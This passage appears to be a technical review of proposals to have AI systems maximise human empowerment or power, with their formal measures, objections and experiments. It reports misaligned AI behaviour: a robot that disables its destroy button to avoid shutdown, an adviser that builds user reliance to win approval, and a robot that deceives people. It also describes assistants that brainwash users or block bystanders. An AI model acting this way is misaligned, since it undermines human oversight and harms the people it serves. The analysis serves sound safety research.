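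In the comments on the post, Cannell stated the claim more formally. Suppose a person's values are a sum Σ βᵗV(wₜ), where V(wₜ) is how good the world is for her at time t and β is her discount factor. Then there is a power function P such that, for a wide class of V, the best plan for P is nearly the same as the best plan for V as β approaches 1. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish this. In the example of the inn and the crossroads, the inn had more POWER, but the crossroads was the better choice for most reward functions.

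Cannell also thinks a helpful system would be technically close to a selfish one. Both need a model of the world that includes themselves and others, and they differ only in whose empowerment they maximise, so most technical obstacles to the helpful system would also obstruct the selfish one. He concedes that both would start by gaining power for themselves, which would make it hard to tell them apart by watching them.

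The objections to this proposal, in the comments and in later papers, concern four faults, and correcting one does not correct the others. The system may push a sensible quantity too far, maximise the wrong quantity, serve the wrong person or rely on a wrong model of the person.

### Too much optimisation

Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, objected that a system whose only goal is to make a person powerful has a reason to stop her from using her power, because she might use it up. Under that goal, she should save money and never spend it, and ideally want nothing except power. Steiner compared changing values to rivers running down to the ocean, because people who started with many different values could all end up wanting only power, and by then would have forgotten what they first valued.

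Cannell agreed that looking far ahead favours saving over spending, but denied that the system would have any incentive to change the person's long-term goals. Cannell added that the system must also keep her recognisably the same person, or it would no longer be empowering her. Steiner replied that this requirement only narrows the search, and that the system would still look for the most powerful being that passes as her. Cannell then accepted a weaker version of the worry, that without such protection the system would keep pressing people to sacrifice the present for the long term.

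Another commenter compared two ways the system could spend a Monday. It could earn money and give it to the person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her into wanting power more, so that she earns more from Tuesday on. The commenter couldn't see how the formula would give the first option a higher score. Cannell answered that a superhuman system would earn money more effectively than anyone it had brainwashed. That is a guess about which method works better, and it gives the system no reason to avoid brainwashing where that takes little effort.

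Saving also shows the danger of letting β approach 1, as Cannell's argument does. Suppose someone has 100 in the bank, it grows by 5% a year, and she will spend it all at once. Spending it after t years is worth 100 × (1.05β)ᵗ to her now. If β is 0.9, she should spend it today, but if β is 0.99, waiting another year is always better, so she never spends the money and gets no benefit from it. This example assumes that she lives for ever and that twice the money is twice as good.

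Cannell's remedy is to use empowerment for the long term and a learned model of human values for the short term, which is why the title says "almost". He expects short-term values to be much easier to learn. This approach requires deciding where the long term begins, and a commenter pointed out that the system becomes short-sighted if the cutoff is short and hoards if it is long.

One commenter also objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, even if evolution gave them these wants because they lead to empowerment. Cannell replied that much of what people enjoy, including most video games, involves gaining control. He added that spending often converts one kind of power into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home reduces empowerment. But he didn't address the commenter's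 point about motive, since a person who goes out for the company would still object to a system that valued her friends as a source of influence.

JenniferRM, another commenter, asked what the system would do if she decided to die after 500 years of a good life. Cannell said a system devoted only to her empowerment would not want her to give up, though by then she might be powerful enough to ignore it, and a system serving all of humanity might tolerate some suicides. She replied that if she had to overpower it or bargain with it to get something she might reasonably want, the proposal had failed. The same objection would apply to any smaller loss of power that she chose. Someone else added the examples of tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree, both of whom choose to have fewer options for a while.

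Cannell defended his position on suicide by arguing that any properly aligned system would prevent it. He imagined a happy man called Bob who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted somebody to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably want the tumour's effects removed. That seems right about Bob, but it doesn't help with the tourist or the protester, who have no illness to cure.

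The two sides also read the Lunar Lander experiment differently. Du and colleagues' copilot hovered instead of landing when its empowerment bonus was too large. The commenter who raised it took this as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell called it a matter of settings in a very short game. He argued that with limited fuel, and years of life ahead after landing, a system maximising empowerment would land safely. He is probably right, but it might land wherever was safest instead of where the pilot wanted to go. Du and colleagues could also see the hovering and reduce the bonus, which is harder when the mistake can't be undone.

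JenniferRM suggested that the system should offer help and wait for permission. Her consent would then override the system's estimate of her power, so the system would no longer be simply maximising empowerment.

### The wrong quantity

One comment described an AI system that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her empowerment is enormous because her actions determine everything, but she can't steer towards anything she wants. The commenter added that people may sensibly prefer less power, for instance so that nobody can destroy the sun with a typo.

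Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalised this kind of worry in a proof. In their example, a person in a hall wants to be in one of the four rooms leading off it. There is also a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each step she can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and block the doors. The researchers measured her empowerment over three steps, counting her influence on the whole course of events and not only on the final state.

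| | switches work | doors work |
|---|---|---|
| possible courses of events | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| chance of reaching the room she wants | 0 | 1 |

With the switches, she can flip any one of the seven or wait, so she has eight distinguishable choices at every step. With the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter any. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore blocks the doors.

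In general, with m switches, N rooms and T steps, the board gives T log₂(m + 1) bits and the doors give log₂(NT + 1). Each further step gives her a fresh choice among all the switches, so it adds log₂(m + 1) bits to the board's score. For the doors, it only adds one more moment at which she could enter a room. With ten steps, the board scores 30 bits and the doors score 5.36. Adding switches also raises the board's score without limit and leaves the doors' score unchanged. With at least N + 1 switches, the board scores higher than the doors at every horizon.

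The result is the same if only the final state counts, rather than the whole course of events. After three steps, the board can be in any of 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the doors leave her in one of five places (2.32 bits). Under this measure, the board's score can never exceed 7 bits however long she plays, but a bigger board would raise that limit.

Csaky had described an agent that wastes its own effort on a panel of useless switches. Here the robot chooses the switches on someone else's behalf, and she loses access to the rooms. The proof shows that this failure can happen, not how often it will. It also assumes that the robot must choose between the doors and the switches, since it would score higher by making both work if it could. But any real assistant has limited time and must choose what to work on.

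Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also proved a result close to the encrypting box example. They consider how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose the person has two possible goals and reaches the one she is pursuing nine times in ten. The observer learns 0.9 bits. If somebody rewires the controls so that each goal's actions bring about the other goal, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants. Channel capacity doesn't change either, as with the switch that is wrong nine times in ten.

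A person could learn to use controls that had been swapped once, but could not learn to use the box if its encryption were strong. Siddharth Reddy and co-authors, whose work Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss, had noticed the same problem with shuffled keyboard keys. To address it, they assumed that people press keys less consistently when an interface makes no sense to them, and rewarded the interface for consistent use. This works only to the extent that the assumption is true.

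### The wrong person

Cannell left open whose empowerment the system should raise. He acknowledged that a system serving a few particular people might seek to end reproduction, and he preferred to empower humanity, or agents in general. He wasn't sure how to combine their empowerment scores, and suggested that it might be enough to treat everyone as one coordinated agent. But that approach could score a population that obeys a dictator as highly as one that governs itself, because both could have the same influence on the world.

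*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied a more ordinary case, in which an assistant serves a user while a bystander is present. The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grids with walls and movable boxes, and described four examples. Four kinds of assistant, each maximising a different estimate of the user's empowerment or choice, reduced the bystander's empowerment. In one grid, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box.

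The 2026 version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a definition, a theorem, 400 generated layouts and a second type of assistant, which infers the user's goal and helps with that. For an assistant following policy π, the bystander's total empowerment is

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ E_B(sₜ) ]

where E_B(s) is an estimate of the bystander's three-step empowerment in state s. The assistant disempowers the bystander if J(π) is lower than J for a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

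The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, with later steps counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

bystander's loss ≥ ηδ − ε

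If an assistant takes five more trade-off actions, each reducing the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits, and the other differences restore at most 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 1.5 bits overall. The theorem mostly just adds up these losses and gains. Nobody can calculate η or ε from a floor plan without first training the assistant, so the theorem doesn't predict which buildings will be a problem. It does show that a narrow corridor isn't enough to cause this loss, because the assistant also has to keep blocking it.

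For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues generated 100 grids of 5 by 5 cells for each of four levels of ability and trained both types of assistant on them. The table gives the share of grids in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| what the assistant can do | maximises the user's empowerment | infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
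| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two types differ significantly only in the last two rows. The new title fits these figures better than the old one, because the empowerment-maximising assistants harmed bystanders less than the alternative did when both were more capable.

The rates depend on how the grids were made and on the baseline. The generator starts the user in a tight spot beside boxes, so the assistant always has something to move. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. In one grid where the assistant could move boxes remotely, the trained assistant left the bystander stuck in a corner, which Yang and colleagues call disempowerment by omission. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box alone would not count as disempowerment.

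In other grids, the assistant did active harm. When maximising empowerment, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It didn't do this when it inferred the user's goal instead. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run.

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which each person had to fetch a key before going to a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It significantly raised the bystander's reward and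 significantly lowered the user's.

This sample is much harsher than the main one, with a disempowerment rate of 96% instead of 27% to 56%. So we can't infer from the remedy's results how far it would reduce the rates in the table, or what the user would lose in grids where there was little harm to begin with. Equal weights are also a choice, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do, which in a hospital corridor could mean dozens of people.

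### The wrong model of the person

In Disempower-Grid, the user and the bystander take the shortest path to their goals, but the empowerment estimate assumes that everybody moves at random after the first step. It measures how much information one person's first move gives about where she is two steps later. On an open grid where a person can stay put or move in four directions, her three-step empowerment is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. The estimate gives about 0.71 bits, because the two random steps remove most of the effect of the first. It also covers only the person's position, so control over boxes counts only if it changes where she can go.

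The mistaken model may even have protected the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal. The empowerment estimate already allowed for a bystander who moves at random, so the assistant that maximised empowerment gained less from freezing them. Yang and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis by changing the model of the bystander.

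Channel capacity can also overestimate what people can do, as POWER does with its lottery player. Cannell points out that some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If an assistant calculates a person's empowerment from the true state of the world, including passwords, it treats her as already controlling that money, so telling her the password doesn't raise her score. People also have limited attention, so an assistant that counts every option as usable might overwhelm someone with long menus and requests for confirmation.

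Cannell suggests correcting this by counting only what a person could realistically work out how to do. The assistant could then ignore her goals, as he intended, but it would need a good model of how she thinks.

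## Human power as the ability to attain goals (2025–2026)

The person with the seven useless switches had 9 bits of empowerment but could not enter the room she wanted. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by measuring a person's power as her ability to attain the many goals she might have. They developed the measure while other researchers were warning that people could lose power to AI systems without any system seizing it.

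### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on them. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI systems did the work, citizens could still vote, but the government would have less reason to care what they want. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each firm or ministry might replace its workers to save money.

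*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to the forecast, because if progress stalled, people might still do enough of the work to keep their influence.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for losses on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

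A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure.

| | share of conversations |
|---|---|
| severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
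| signs that the user did adopt a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| signs that the user took an action that didn't fit her values | 0.018% |
| moderate or severe potential of any type, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| the same, in conversations about software | under 1% |

The worst cases included users who took the assistant's agreement as proof that people were spying on them, and users who immediately regretted sending romantic messages the assistant had written. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them is 76,000. Actual harm is probably undercounted, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

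The ratings are less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But a rater who called everything "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe", so this is weak evidence that the model can reliably tell mild from moderate, which the 8% depends on.

Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers don't know why. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, which is worrying if developers train assistants on user approval.

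The study doesn't measure power as the ability to bring things about. In one of its examples, a busy person asks an AI system to write her comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misstates her view. The study's definition counts her as disempowered, even though she could have written the comment herself and so has the same options as before. The study's rates therefore don't measure whether people can do less than they could a year ago.

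### Losing control to an adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that a system that only gives advice may not be safe, even though anyone can ignore the advice, because people gradually stop checking advice that is usually right. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

In his model, ε is the share of the time that a person does what the adviser says. It changes after each message:

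new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser earns approval for a good answer and extra approval proportional to ε, because people who rely on an adviser question it less.

Suppose that reliance never fades and the adviser can choose a slightly worse answer that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, this answer lowers approval by 0.1 now and, if the person starts with no reliance, adds 0.01 to ε, which raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount of 0.95 per round, the total gain is 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. An adviser that maximises approval will therefore always give its best answer in conversations of 15 rounds, but not in conversations of 16. In an endless relationship, it would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47% of the time.

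Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. If she would always choose a worthwhile task on her own, then by the time the adviser has steered her to an easier one, she has lost 47% of what she could guarantee. Checking at launch that no single answer can do much harm would miss this loss, because her reliance on the adviser grows afterwards. A fixed cap on reliance limits the loss, and wiping the adviser's influence every 15 rounds removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice she has already followed.

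All of this assumes that approval rises with reliance. The approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study are consistent with that, but those users may have liked the assistant because it agreed with them. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, which is often why people ask for it.

### From one goal to one person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built their measure from a list of design choices, and in 2026 they derived most of it from axioms. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability C for goal g in state s is 1 if s already belongs to g. Otherwise it is

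C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

and it is 0 if the world has reached an end state outside g. C is therefore the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The probabilities come from a model of how she, other people and the robot behave, so C, unlike POWER, allows for her habits and mistakes.

The axioms for C require that it depend only on how likely each course of events is, that it be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach and 1 exactly when the person has attained it, and that it rise with the capabilities one step later. They also include an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory. Together, the axioms imply that C is a function of an average, but that average could be of the squares of the next capabilities, for example. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the plain average because it is the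 simplest.

The formula for individual power leaves much less to choice:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The axioms fix its form as follows:

- Goals have no special labels, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power. Power must then depend on a sum, with one term for each goal.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Each term must then grow faster and faster as C rises.
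- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which situation gives more power, and unreachable goals add nothing. Each term must then be C raised to a power ζ, and the previous axiom makes ζ greater than 1.
- Power over two unrelated matters adds up, which requires the logarithm.

The second axiom is a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total. With ζ = 1, both people have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

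Here are the scores of the two rooms for a rational occupant, if her possible goals are the end states and delay doesn't matter:

| individual power in bits | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| room A | 1 | 1 |
| room B | 1.263 | 0.941 |
| room B, decayed | 0 | −1.585 |

Room B scores log₂(3 × 0.8) in the first column and log₂(3 × 0.64) in the second. The rooms tie when ζ is about 1.82, so the axioms, which require only that ζ be above 1, don't settle which room gives more power. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone picks one of the k goals, ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ k bits. They find this symmetry natural because chance has all the power in the second case. This argument has little to do with how much people value reliability.

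At an exponent of 1, a rational person's individual power in a single choice is at least as great as her empowerment. The full measure also requires every state, including her current one, to belong to some goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.

### Adding up people, time and uncertainty

The combined power of several people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. If ξ is 1, a person who can attain n goals for certain contributes 1/n to the sum, and the robot tries to make the sum small. Raising somebody from two goals to four lowers it by 0.25, while raising somebody from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by 0.0005.

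The axioms again require a sum with one term per person, and rankings that don't change when everything takes longer. They also require that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Heitzig and Potham then need only one of two further axioms, either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

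With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who also has two options can make up for taking away a person's last choice between two options. With ξ at 2, gains to three such people can't make up for it, and with ξ at 3, gains to seven can't. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. In a large population, however, it protects those rights only weakly. With ξ at 1, a thousand people who each go from 1 bit to 1.002 bits of power outweigh one person's loss of her last choice.

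Long-term power, L, combines the values of P over time and over what might happen. In its simplest version it is

L = −log₂ E[ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t, γ is now the robot's own discount, and E is the average over possible futures. The axioms for time and for uncertainty each allow three forms, which are neutral towards unevenness, favour it or count against it. Heitzig and Potham chose the last both times. With η at 1 and almost no discounting, two steps at 2 bits each beat one step at 1 bit followed by one at 4, because ¼ + ¼ is less than ½ + 1/16. For the same reason, a certain 2 bits beats a coin toss between 1 bit and 4.

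The robot is more likely to take actions with higher L, but it doesn't always take the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and fully maximising the measure might drive those aspects to terrible values.

### What such a robot would do

**Menus.** A robot can offer a person any number of options, each fulfilling a different goal. Suppose she is 11 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. With ζ at 2, her power depends on the length of the menu like this:

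| options | chance that she gets what she wants | individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 73% | 1.43 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.60 |
| 20 | 37% | 1.43 |

The general rule is to offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where e^β is 11 in this example. This improves on maximising empowerment, which would lead the robot to offer as many options as possible. But with ζ at 2 the rule gives a menu of ten, from which she picks the wrong option 45% of the time. A more careful person would get a longer menu and still be wrong about half the time. Most people would rather have a shorter menu, and raising ζ to 3 would cut it to five options.

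**Confirmation.** A person tells a robot to do A or B, and has a 10% chance of making a mistake each time she gives or confirms an order. If she fails to confirm, they start again. Each exchange reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. After this discount, her capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, 0.958 if it asks twice and 0.941 if it asks three times. The robot should therefore ask once, although the 2025 paper gave two as the best number for the same error rate and discount. The robot does eventually obey, because otherwise she couldn't attain either goal.

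A robot can increase a person's power by making commitments. Suppose it has two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. If the buttons are unlabelled, a person gets the drink she wants half the time, and with ζ = 2 her power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If they have labels that the robot is bound to honour, her power is 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if the person is rational and the robot can bind itself, the robot does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, because she can then plan around it.

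**Pause and destroy buttons.** Suppose a robot's help is worth 2 bits to a person. When she can, she pauses it in one step out of 20 and destroys it in one out of 100. Each working button gives her one more bit, because she can press it or leave it alone. With ξ and η at 1 and a discount of 0.99, these are the discounted sums that the robot tries to keep low, scaled so that having neither button scores 100:

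| working buttons | sum |
|---|---|
| neither | 100 |
| pause only | 57 |
| pause and destroy | 213 |

The robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to the human. Heitzig and Potham predict this behavior for most settings. The robot would leave both buttons working if the human were very unlikely to destroy it.

The pause button is less secure than this suggests. If the robot's help is worth d bits, it keeps the button only if she would use it in fewer than about one in every 2^d − 1 steps. This limit falls as the robot becomes more useful, from one step in three at 2 bits to about one in 1,000 at 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's simulation of a 10-bit robot gives a much higher limit, about one step in 11. But their appendix raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas their formula for L raises 2 to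 minus the number of bits.

### Where the measure could fail

Heitzig and Potham themselves list several worrying incentives for the robot. It might refuse to be paused or destroyed, or gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also deceive people about each other. For example, if neighbours would save water only if they expected the others to, the robot could convince them that the others will, whether or not that is true. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating such false beliefs, but say it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises total human power. That defence assumes that their measure of power is right, which is still in question.

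The measure can also miss a person's dependence on the robot. A driver who can reach any of eight addresses with the robot's directions has 3 bits of power, even if she could find only two of them alone. A robot that keeps giving her directions therefore has little reason to teach her the routes. By Oberman's definition, which counts only what she can guarantee, her power falls as she comes to rely on the robot. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or turn against people at any time, which would give it a reason to teach her.

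This approach depends on the robot's model of the person. If the robot overestimates how well people choose, it will also overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient errors of this kind.

The set of goals matters as much. If the person in the hall has five possible goals, one for each place she could be, working doors give her 2.32 bits and working switches give her 0. But Heitzig and Potham also consider making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose the set. Each arrangement of the switches is then a goal, and after three steps the switches give her 6 bits, so the robot would block the doors again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, mention a companion manuscript on how a system with this kind of objective could game the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective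 by itself.

The formula for P also gives odd results when the population changes. Every person with finite power adds to the sum, so a birth always lowers P, however good the child's prospects. A death raises it if the robot stops counting the dead. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed population and say only that problems of population ethics are likely to arise on a large scale.

The 2025 paper tested the approach on one small grid. A locked door separated a simulated person from her goal, and the robot, which didn't know what the goal was, treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A robot that maximised her channel capacity would have had the same reason to open the door, so the experiment doesn't test what is new about the measure. The predictions about menus, confirmations and buttons come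 from calculations on toy models. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach, and for tests with real people in large environments where safety matters.

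## Where the measures agree, where they disagree, and what their scores depend on

The last column of this table shows how often each of room B's levers would have to reach its own end state for room B to match room A, if the misses still split evenly between the other two end states.

| measure | room A | room B | favours | room B catches up at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of levers | 2 | 3 | B | always ahead |
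| entropy of the end state, levers pulled equally often (bits) | 1 | 1.585 | B | always ahead |
| individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 1 | 1.263 | B | 67% |
| relative reachability penalty for choosing the room (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.40 | B | 67% |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.675 | B | 78% |
| individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 1 | 0.941 | A | 82% |
| share of reward functions that the room suits better | 51.3% | 48.7% | A | 82% |
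| empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.663 | A | 90% |
| Dahl's M | 1 | 0.7 | A | 100% |
| end states the occupant can be sure of reaching | 2 | 0 | A | 100% |

If room B's levers worked 60% of the time, every measure except the top two would rank room A higher. If they worked 95% of the time, every measure except the bottom two would rank room B higher. The measures disagree most between these two rates, where the example's 80% falls.

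The measures disagree because they treat a miss differently. Misses don't affect the number of levers or the entropy of the end state. Under POWER, the end state reached by a miss still has some value. The best of room B's three end states is worth 0.75 on average and the other two average 0.375, so missing one time in five lowers the average by only 0.075. A miss adds nothing to individual power, which is the sum of the occupant's chances of attaining each goal, each raised to an exponent. A higher exponent shrinks the uncertain chances.

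The misses in room B lower empowerment by 0.922 bits, because the end state does not show for certain which lever was pulled. Dahl's M compares two levers on a single outcome, so adding a third lever does not change the score. The share of reward functions that favor one room over the other does not measure how much better that room is.

The right treatment depends on how much the agent still gets when it misses the end state it aimed for. POWER's score is reasonable if the end states are lunches, because the agent still gets a meal from the wrong one, but if they are antidotes and only one will work, reaching the wrong one is worth nothing.

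When every lever works perfectly and every end state is a possible goal, empowerment, individual power and POWER all rank rooms by their number of levers, because there are no misses for them to score differently. They still differ in how much they increase with an extra lever. Going from two levers to three adds 0.585 bits to empowerment and 0.083 to POWER.

### A chain of bounds from goals to influence

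Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that individual power and empowerment are connected through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the events that follow, or how much an observer would learn about her goal by watching. The theorem is

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from her actions to events ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce over the whole course of events, including ways that react to events. The agent's actual behaviour therefore can't produce more directed information than her empowerment. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information her behaviour produces, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

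The floor comes from individual power. Suppose that she has N equally likely goals, that no course of events satisfies two of them, and that an observer guesses she wanted whichever goal she attained. The guess is right at least as often as she attains her goal, so individual power I limits the observer's error rate e. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can remain:

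floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and the floor is zero if the guess might be no better than chance. In room B, individual power at an exponent of 1 is 1.263 bits, so e is 0.2 and the floor is 1.585 − 0.722 − 0.2 = 0.663 bits. That equals the occupant's empowerment, so all four quantities are 0.663 bits. In room A, all four are 1 bit.

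The floor therefore favours room A, although it is calculated from individual power, which favours room B. The floor is certain to rise with individual power only if the number of goals stays the same, and the calculation used three goals in room B and two in room A. It also depends on the exponent. At an exponent of 2, room B's floor is only 0.282 bits, because squaring understates how often the occupant succeeds.

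In other situations the four quantities differ. Someone with eight reliable levers and two possible goals has 3 bits of empowerment but can reveal at most 1 bit about her goal. If someone in room A pulls the wrong lever one time in ten, her actions still transmit 1 bit to the end state, but only 0.531 bits of that are about her goal. The other 0.469 bits come from her mistakes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why events may fail to reveal a goal. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, as when a person walks to the kitchen whether she wants tea or coffee. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, events can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. Different behaviours may also lead to the same events, as when noise hides what the person did.

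### Why the chain doesn't work in reverse

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent achieves its goals, as the board of useless switches showed. High goal revelation doesn't either. When somebody swapped a person's controls so that she never got what she wanted, an observer could still learn 0.9 bits about her goal. The swap changes only one of the four quantities in the chain, the floor, which falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

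So no measure that such a relabelling of goals leaves unchanged, including goal revelation, can guarantee a person any chance of getting what she wants. An assistant trained to raise such a measure would have no reason to prefer the normal controls.

The same property is harmless in skill discovery. An agent can swap the numbers of its skills freely, because a skill has no meaning beyond what the agent does with it. But a person's goals have a meaning apart from what she does.

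The proof assumes that she keeps acting as before, so it matters most for controls that people can't figure out or can't try more than once.

### How often the measures pick the same state

These examples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with random probabilities. Any outcome could be her goal, and she always took the action most likely to achieve it.

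The four quantities followed the proven order in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The next table compares how the measures ranked the 50 states of an environment. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures ranked the states in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

| | rank correlation | same best state |
|---|---|---|
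| empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not reported |

Because every state had five goals, the floor ranks the states exactly as individual power does at an exponent of 1. The correlation of 0.58 is therefore also the correlation between empowerment and individual power, which means that these two measures ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way.

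Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say the measures agree on the best state about as often as a coin lands heads. This comparison understates the agreement, since two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2% of the time. Near misses were also common, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

The setup favours agreement, however, because the person had no useless switches to control and nobody had swapped her controls. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation dropped from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments are far larger, so the simulation gives little reason to substitute one measure for another.

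### A floor from interaction logs

Individual power depends on what a person would achieve if she had other goals, which nobody can observe. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived a second floor from two figures that a deployed system's logs could supply. One is P, the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is K, the average number of possible goals that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them. If there are N equally common goals, a session would satisfy a randomly chosen one with probability q = K/N, and

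goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Unlike the floor from individual power, this one allows goals to overlap. Suppose a household robot's users have eight possible goals and a typical session satisfies two of them, so q is 0.25:

| users who attain their goal | floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.961 |
| 50% | 0.208 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.415 |

The floor rises again when P falls below q, because a robot that reliably avoids what each user wants also reveals what she wants. Anyone monitoring the floor would therefore have to check that P is above q. It might be better to monitor P and q directly, since P measures how often people get their way and the floor adds only a correction for chance.

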